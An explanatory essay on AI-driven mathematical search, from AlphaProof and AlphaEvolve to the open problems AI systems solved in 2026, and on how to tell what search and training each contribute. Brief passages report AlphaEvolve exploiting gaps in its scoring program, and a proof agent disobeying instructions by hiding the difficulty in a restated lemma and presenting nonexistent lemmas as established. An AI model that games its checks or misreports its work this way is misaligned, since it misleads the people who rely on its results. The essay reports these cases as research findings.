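AlphaProof's network first learned from code, mathematical text and about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. For the main reinforcement learning phase, a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof can still learn from a wrong translation by proving or disproving it.

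The developers favoured problems that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and had it search more on those it had recently failed to solve. The network learned only from completed proofs and disproofs, not from failed attempts. In the letter experiment of Abdulsalam and colleagues, imitating successes spread invalid shortcuts. AlphaProof could not pick up that kind of error because Lean accepts only valid steps.

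For the hardest problems, the developers trained the network again, one target problem at a time. Gemini wrote simpler versions of the target, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous statements, then used the most promising ones to write more. This produced hundreds of thousands of variants for each target. A copy of AlphaProof trained on the variants and the target together until it proved the target or ran out of computing time. The variants give the learner problems of intermediate difficulty, which it would not get from the target alone.

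Hubert and colleagues measured the benefit on 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and 189 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. They counted computing time on TPUs, Google's chips for AI:

| Computing time per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search for 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
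| Training on variants for 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants for 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row used 1,000 times as much computing time as the 12-hour search, so the gain can't all be due to training. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours, each tenfold increase in search added about four points. If search alone had continued to improve at that rate, it would have reached about 56% on the Olympiad problems and 53% on the Putnam. Training did slightly better, although search might have levelled off before reaching those figures.

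At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of training on variants of each. Only five human contestants solved Problem 6. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and the two systems together scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof's main training had taken about 80,000 TPU days, and translating problems had taken about 100,000 more.

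This was the first time an AI system had reached Olympiad medal standard. A year later, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), several AI models solved five of the six problems.

### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, searches for mathematical objects by writing and improving computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. An ordinary search would add and remove links one at a time, whereas AlphaEvolve changes a program that produces the network.

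The system keeps an archive of programs. It repeatedly selects some of the better ones, uses a language model to modify them, and runs and scores the results. The highest-scoring programs become starting points for further changes.

Searching among programs favours objects with some pattern, because a short program may be able to generate a highly symmetrical network even if the network has hundreds of links. But calling a language model takes far more computation than changing one link, so in AlphaEvolve's main mode each program is itself a search method. It has a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and a program from a single call to the model can test millions of objects. Early programs may search widely, while later ones may make small adjustments to a nearly finished object.

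The language model's parameters do not change during this process. AlphaEvolve stores its programs outside the model, so a promising program stays available even if the model would rarely write it again. The stored programs also change the model's prompt, so even a model that usually tries a narrow range of ideas may produce different ones when it starts from different programs.

An archive can also narrow if the system always modifies the highest-scoring program, because the other programs soon become minor variations of that one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains a common safeguard, which is to keep several separate populations, or islands, and only occasionally copy the best programs between them. This prevents an early success on one island from immediately displacing the programs on the others.

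### When a high score leads the wrong way

The argument for keeping solutions that look worse is older than language models. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that a score measuring progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching that goal, a problem they called deception.

Suppose a robot in a maze earns a higher score the closer it gets to the exit. If only a wall separates a dead end from the exit, the search will favour robots that drive into the dead end. The correct route may first lead away from the exit, and every step of that detour lowers the score. The two Andrews–Curtis pairs that greedy search missed were similarly difficult because their strings had to grow before they could shrink.

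Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards behaviour that differs from what came before, regardless of the distance to the exit. In the maze, for example, it could reward a robot for stopping where no earlier robot had stopped. Once many robots have ended up in the dead end, another that stops there earns little reward, and the search spreads into the rest of the maze. In Lehman and Stanley's maze and two-legged walking tasks, novelty search did significantly better than pursuing the goal directly.

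This works when there are few enough kinds of behaviour that trying new ones eventually leads to the goal. It would not open the silent ten-dial lock, and neither would a bonus for untried codes. A maze has far fewer places to stop than the lock has codes, and reaching one place makes it easier to reach those beyond it.

A later method, MAP-Elites, keeps the score but applies it only among similar solutions. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) describes it as finding the best solution at each point in a space of features that the user chooses. For programs, the features might be length and running time. The method divides this space into cells and repeats the following steps, as *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) sets them out:

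1. Choose a solution from the archive and change a copy of it.
2. Measure the new solution's score and features.
3. If its cell is empty, store the solution there. Otherwise, keep whichever of the two solutions has the higher score.

Suppose the archive holds long programs that score 0.9 and one short program that scores 0.7. An archive that kept only the highest scores would soon drop the short program. MAP-Elites keeps it because it is the best short program found so far, and a later change might raise its score to 0.95. When choosing which stored solution to modify, picking each one equally often, whatever its score, works surprisingly well.

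*ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's archive draws on both MAP-Elites and islands, though AlphaEvolve's developers gave few details. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, gives each island its own grid of cells. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared two forms of MAP-Elites with an archive that kept only the highest-scoring programs, and beat AlphaEvolve's results only with MAP-Elites.

Someone still has to choose the features, and a feature such as program length may not show whether two programs use the same idea. Bonuses for rare answers had a similar weakness.

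### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They included problems they had attempted only briefly, so the results give a fairer picture than a list of successes would. By Quanta Magazine's count, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest.

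Gómez-Serrano said that an expert could probably have obtained any one of these results in a few months. AlphaEvolve typically took a day or two, and the researchers were not experts in many of the fields. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average.

One experiment showed how much a small hint could matter. The task was to make a Nikodym set as small as possible in a grid of q × q points, with arithmetic in a finite number system. For every point in the grid, such a set must contain a line through that point, except possibly the point itself.

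Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q log q. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to do it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later found several that left out the full number. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 points and q^(3/2) is about 1 million, from a grid of 104 million. AlphaEvolve could evidently write the better programs without being told how, but its search had not reached them before the hint. For an open problem, nobody can be certain that such a hint is correct.

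Expert advice in the prompt almost always improved the results. Adding a weaker model sometimes helped too. Its ideas were worse on average, but Georgiev and colleagues suggest they added variety. On one easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the best published result was to run the weak model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. However, the weak model could not find the most elaborate constructions for the harder Nikodym problem.

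The form of the score also mattered. One problem is to find how many cylinders can all touch one another. A count of touching cylinders doesn't reflect how close the others are to touching, so the researchers used a score based on the distances between them, which made the search faster and more successful. They found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did poorly on problems without a smooth score of this kind.

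AlphaEvolve also exploited mistakes in the scoring. When a condition had to hold everywhere but the scoring program tested it only at certain points, AlphaEvolve could find objects that met the condition at those points but broke it in between. *Effective Harness Engineering* describes a system in which a second agent reads new programs and rejects those that exploit the score. The system in *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025), which searched for faster ways to train a small language model, was stricter. It replaced the parts of each program that could have altered the test data or the measure of success.

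Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, where the difficulty is combining standard ideas in the right way. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

A search can still find something its users did not ask for. In a later project, five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for complicated structures among the ways of reordering a deck of cards. The resulting program led them to large higher-dimensional cubes that nobody had noticed in 50 years. The score did not involve cubes, and the mathematicians recognised them only by working out what the program did.

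### Training for one excellent result

AlphaEvolve improves its archive during a search but leaves its language model unchanged. TTT-Discover, a method by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, also trains the model while it works on a single problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which can favour safe attempts, even though only the best attempt matters for a discovery.

Suppose one approach always scores 0.9, and another scores 0.5 in 99% of attempts and 1.0 in the rest. The risky approach averages only 0.505, so ordinary training would abandon it, even if 0.9 is already known and 1.0 would be a discovery. TTT-Discover instead maximises

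log E[ e^(βR) ]

where R is the reward and β controls how much the highest rewards count. With β = 10, the safe approach is worth 9.0 and the risky one 5.9. With β = 100, they are worth 90 and 95.4, so training now favours the risky approach.

A suitable β depends on how close together the rewards are. One of the test problems, posed by Paul Erdős, asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. A construction's reward is 1 divided by the bound it achieves. Improving the bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876 raises the reward only from 2.6252 to 2.6255, so β would have to be about 2,100 for the better construction to count twice as much. But a β that large makes training unstable early on, when rewards differ widely. The method therefore adjusts β during training by limiting how far each update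 can move the policy.

TTT-Discover also stores earlier solutions and uses them as starting points. It chooses among them with a rule based on AlphaZero's, but scores each solution by the best result it has led to rather than the average.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and made 512 attempts at each of 50 training steps. A run cost about $500. These are some of the results, where lower is better in the first three rows:

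| Problem | Best human result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |
| Program for an A100 chip, running time | 4,531 μs | 2,198 μs |
| Program for an H100 chip, running time | 1,371 μs | 1,161 μs |
| Programming contest, score | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data, score | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The previous best AI result on the overlap problem was 0.380924. TTT-Discover improved on the human result by 17 times as much as that earlier AI result did, though still by only about 0.013%. The researchers also gave OpenEvolve the same model and number of attempts, but they warn that the comparison was not entirely fair because OpenEvolve's long prompts caused many answers to be cut off.

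Narrowing matters less in this kind of training because the model doesn't need to solve other problems afterwards. It can lose every approach except the one that works on this problem. But it can still settle on a poor approach too early, which is why the training method stores earlier solutions.

### Formal proofs of open problems

Most open problems require a proof, and a proof checker gives no score for a nearly complete one. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested several ways of searching under this condition. In their simplest agent, a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes or edits a Lean proof, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. If the proof still has gaps after a round of edits, the model adds notes on what it has learned and starts another round from there.

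The full version adds two kinds of search. It can use AlphaProof to try to prove or disprove individual gaps, and it keeps an archive of unfinished proofs that several agents work from. Because Lean can't rank these unfinished proofs, a cheaper language model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns the comparisons into chess-style ratings and uses them, again with a bonus for exploration, to decide which proofs to develop.

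One of the problems it solved, open since 1996, concerns sums of two whole numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. The question was whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of all whole numbers, however far one counts, and the answer is no. In one recorded attempt, AlphaProof filled every gap in the proof except the central one. The language model split that gap into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved them all.

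The full agent attempted 353 open problems from a collection posed by Erdős and his collaborators and solved 9 of them (2.5%), including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number patterns.

Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting failed searches. If all 353 searches had cost $300 each, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The real figure may be higher, since failed searches ran for up to 3,000 rounds.

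Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the basic agent on the nine problems the full agent had solved, and it solved all nine. The full agent cost between a half and a fifth as much as the basic agent on two of the hardest, including the one about digits, but about twice as much on most of the others. Choosing problems the full agent had already solved favoured that agent, if anything. The researchers did not run the basic agent on the other 344 problems, so nobody knows whether it would have solved any of them.

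The choice of language model mattered more than the extra search. The same basic loop solved none of the nine problems with smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof's tree search on its own also solved none. Lean's error messages also gave the model more information than a bare pass or fail. These results support using search guided by a strong model, but they give little reason to think that elaborate search can make up for a weak one.

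### What search can't score

The highest-rated unfinished proofs show how hard it is to measure progress. In a sample of failures, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the agent often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. It did this even when told not to. Other proofs relied on nonexistent lemmas that the agent described as established results. Such proofs can look almost finished to a rater even though the agent hasn't started on the hard part.

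Problems that ask for an object are easier to score. *CURIO* (2026), a study of curiosity-driven learning on single problems, uses seven tasks, including packing circles and removing noise from data. In every task, the model writes a program and an automatic scorer gives its result a number. A slightly better packing earns a slightly higher score, so the scores can guide the search before it reaches a record.

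For many mathematical questions, such a score helps with only part of the problem. AlphaEvolve can show that a small Nikodym set exists by producing one, but showing that no smaller set exists requires a proof that covers every possible set. A search for such a proof has to rely on the guide's judgement of which unfinished arguments are worth continuing.

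## What the open problems solved by AI in 2026 show

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked the open problems of mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 in the six months to December 2026, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Open problems test the arguments about exploration in a way that exercises can't, because no training data contained the solutions and nobody could have written hints or milestones that led to them. But the companies ran their models to get results, not to compare training methods, and they disclosed much more about the results than about how they got them.

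### A counterexample few people were looking for

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got slightly more from a grid with carefully chosen spacing. He conjectured that the number never exceeds n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

An internal model at OpenAI (2026) disproved this in May. It constructed sets of points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed as n grows. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the disproof the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model.

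Each point in Erdős's grid can be written as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from larger systems called number fields. The degree of a field is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, which is two for numbers of the form a + bi.

*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, explains why people had missed this. Sawin points out that the natural first step is to choose one field and let the region containing the points grow. Every field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help. The proof instead fixes the size of the region and lets the degree of the field grow. A search that kept only constructions better than Erdős's would have stopped at the first step, like the robot that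 drives into the dead end nearest the exit.

Most experts also believed the conjecture, so few of them tried to disprove it. Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but trying to disprove the conjecture never occurred to him. The field resembled the greedy learner with two buttons, which never retries the option that looked worse. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one.

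Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by

2^k + t

where k is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is the time the reconstruction takes. The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try every set of that length. Twenty bits allow about a million sets, and forty bits allow about a trillion.

For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try fields of increasing degree. Gowers suspects that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than the list for a celebrated human proof about a related problem. His measure is close to coverage expressed in bits. If the length of each hint reflects how unlikely the model is to think of it, a proof that needs k bits of hints appears about once in 2^k attempts.

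Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Measurements such as pass@k don't capture this exploration because they count whole attempts. If a model tries 100 ideas in one attempt and each has a 1% chance of working, the attempt succeeds 63% of the time. A model could therefore begin every attempt in much the same way and still explore widely within each one.

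OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no training aimed at mathematics and no added system for searching proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the mathematics in one shot, and people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI later measured how the success rate on this problem changed with the computing power used for thinking. It did not say how many problems were in the collection, how many attempts the model made at them, or how it trained the model.

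### One map among 10^433

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant of such a map indicates whether it can be undone near a given point. The conjecture said that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that in July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample he had found with the company's model Fable. It is a map in three variables whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be undone.

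Anyone can check the counterexample in minutes, but finding it is much harder. Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The polynomials in the map have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have degree up to 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must all be zero, but a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. Three such polynomials have 360 coefficients in total. In this map they are all whole numbers from −3 to 12, and trying every combination in that range would mean checking about 10^433 maps.

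However, the map has a much shorter description. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different starting pairs give the same product. The counterexample is a three-dimensional slice of this multiplication. A search through ideas like this one has far fewer possibilities than a search through coefficients.

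Mathematicians worked out this explanation after seeing the map, so it doesn't show how Fable found the map. In *Brute intelligence*, benn suggests that such systems succeed by making educated guesses, testing them and adjusting, far faster than people can. The essay also quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who was not surprised and would expect AI to find any concise counterexample that people had missed only because the search was tedious.

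*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the counterexample map. It is not clear from this credit how many attempts Fable made or how much Alpöge guided it.

### An improvement no experiment could detect

To refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, the models had to find an algorithm for 3-SAT and prove that its running time grows more slowly than any exponential. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than exhaustive search only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

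So nobody could have found the algorithm by running and scoring programs, as AlphaEvolve does. Progress could only show up in a mathematical argument about its running time. The result is good evidence that a model can work through a long problem without an external score for partial progress, which would have been impossible if the problem were like the silent ten-dial lock.

OpenAI and Anthropic reached their refutations independently in the same month. That would be extremely unlikely if each discovery had depended on one-in-a-trillion luck. It is more likely that both models had a reasonable chance of success, or that both companies ran a great deal of search.

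Anthropic reported that its model found the core algorithm without human input. People did more of the work after the discovery. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, check and release the company's result. Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the team produced a clearer one before publication.

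### Working through lists of problems

Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof, noted that people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results had come from running models on entire lists of problems.

This helps explain why Erdős problems were among the first that AI solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom collected them on a website and chose a sensible version of any that Erdős had stated unclearly. Bloom suspected that modern techniques unknown to Erdős could solve many of the more obscure ones. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, although some of these had older solutions that people rediscovered. A model could therefore start from a long list of precise questions, many of which had received little attention. The unit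 distance problem was an exception, because nearly everyone in its field had thought about it.

The number of failures matters as much as the number of successes. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten further problems in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many others it had tried. theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated an unconfirmed rumour that the number was about 500, which would mean a success rate of about 2%.

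In October, OpenAI released more results, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted (9%). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses the release. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing power per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about 11 times that, or $1,100 to $11,000, including the failures.

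At least one major result, about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, did not come from this standard procedure. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

These figures put a rough limit on how rare the solutions can have been. If OpenAI had run its model 1,000 times on each of the 4,000 problems, and each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, it would have solved about four problems. Solving 372 with that many runs would have required an average success rate of at least one in 11,000. If the model made only one attempt at each problem, the average would have been 9%. So the model could find good solutions to hundreds of open problems in a modest number of attempts. The other 3,600 or so may include many with success rates near zero.

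In May, Gowers was relieved that the unit distance result was a disproof, because he could imagine a model finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, without deep insight. Counterexamples made up only 21% of the October release, which is some evidence that AI doesn't succeed mainly in this way. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. But a proof can also come from trying many ideas, so these shares don't rule out luck as part of the explanation.

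### Ten billion billion elliptic curves

The search for elliptic curves of high rank has gone less well. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form

y² = x³ + ax + b

and its rank is, roughly, how many independent starting points one needs to generate all its solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. In 2006 Noam Elkies found one with rank at least 28, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun found one with rank at least 29.

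This looks like an ideal problem for AI, because a computer can check trillions of curves in search of a higher rank. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge and Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31 in August, and that searchers using AI have since found thousands more. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist prominent in the search, estimates that he and others have checked about 10^19 curves. Three of them, or about one in three billion billion, have rank at least 32.

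All the record curves came from a technique that Elkies devised in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. The search is an example of a system exploring very thoroughly within a method that someone else supplied. The record rose by three, but nobody has found a way to produce curves of ever higher rank. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the record curves, had half expected some unpublished method to produce a new record every week, but that did not happen.

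Still, this is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems. Nobody knows whether ranks have a maximum, so a method for ever higher ranks may not exist. People had also gone 18 years without improving on the 2006 record, and Li has found several other surfaces that work about as well as Elkies's. Searching for a better curve also differs from searching for a better method. A program that checks 10^19 curves mostly repeats the same approach, whereas the unit distance model was free to change its approach entirely.

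### How each side can read the results

Language models solved important open problems in 2026 despite vast search spaces. This refutes the argument that the size of the space would stop them, but not a more careful argument about coverage, meaning the model's chance of producing the needed ideas. It holds that the models solved problems for which coverage was reasonably high, perhaps because the ideas were already in the literature. But this explanation can fit any outcome, because either success or failure can be attributed to coverage after the fact. Predicting an outcome would require estimating coverage before the attempt, for example by asking experts how many bits of hints a solution is likely to need, and experts can't do this reliably for a problem nobody has solved.

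If training narrows a model, a trained model should stop trying unusual methods. The reasoning on the unit distance problem is evidence against an extreme version of this claim, since it contained many different ideas and the one that worked was unpopular with experts. Milder narrowing could easily have gone unnoticed, because a list of solved problems can't include those that only a less narrow model would have solved. Yue and colleagues measured such losses by comparing each trained model with its base model.

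Researchers who think training builds new procedures from known parts can point to the unit distance proof. Its main ingredients came from earlier work in number theory, and the new step was to combine them and let the degree of the field grow. Tsimerman had considered that step but found it hard to pursue because there were many ways to set up the construction and each took a long time to check. He suggests that AI systems may be able to work on such problems for longer than people without becoming overwhelmed. Reinforcement learning could plausibly teach this skill, since it rewards long attempts that end in a correct answer. But a model might also have learned to combine ideas in this way from its pretraining data.

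### Separating the ingredients

One success disproves the claim that AI can't solve a problem, but it doesn't show which part of the system made the difference. The same published proof could come from a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt or from one with a 50% chance. The first has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, and the second needs only seven attempts to do as well.

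Several factors could explain the results of 2026. Pretraining supplied the theorems and techniques. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to keep going, check their work and drop bad ideas. Larger models may have been better at all of this, and hours of thinking gave them time to search. People chose the problems and, in some cases, guided the work. Alpöge solved the Riemann hypothesis in November working with internal Claude models, and it is unclear how much of that work was his and how much was theirs.

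OpenAI measured how success on the unit distance problem depended on thinking time, but only for models it had already trained. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to run the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with both small and large amounts of search. Suppose the base model solved 1% of a set of problems with little search and 8% with a lot, while the trained model solved 2% and 9%. Most of the improvement would then have come from search. If the base model instead solved 1% with either amount of search and the trained model solved 8%, the improvement would have come from training.

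The base model might fail only because its arguments are too short. The comparison therefore needs a third model that has learned to write long solutions by imitating human-written ones, with no reinforcement learning. If it instead imitated solutions from a model trained with reinforcement learning, it could pick up what that training had taught the other model. All three models would need to be given the same total amount of computation for solving the problems.

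The researchers would also have to choose the problems before running any of the models, check every proof by machine, and report every attempt. If the base model failed all 10,000 attempts at a problem, its success rate would probably be below 0.03%. A trained model that solved the same problem in 5% of attempts would then be more than 150 times as likely to succeed. Repeated attempts would also show whether the base model solved any problems or used any methods that the trained model no longer did.

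OpenAI's list of about 4,000 problems would be a good starting point for a test, provided the models' training data predated the solutions. Testing only the 372 problems with results would favour the model that produced them, so the sample would also have to include problems without results.
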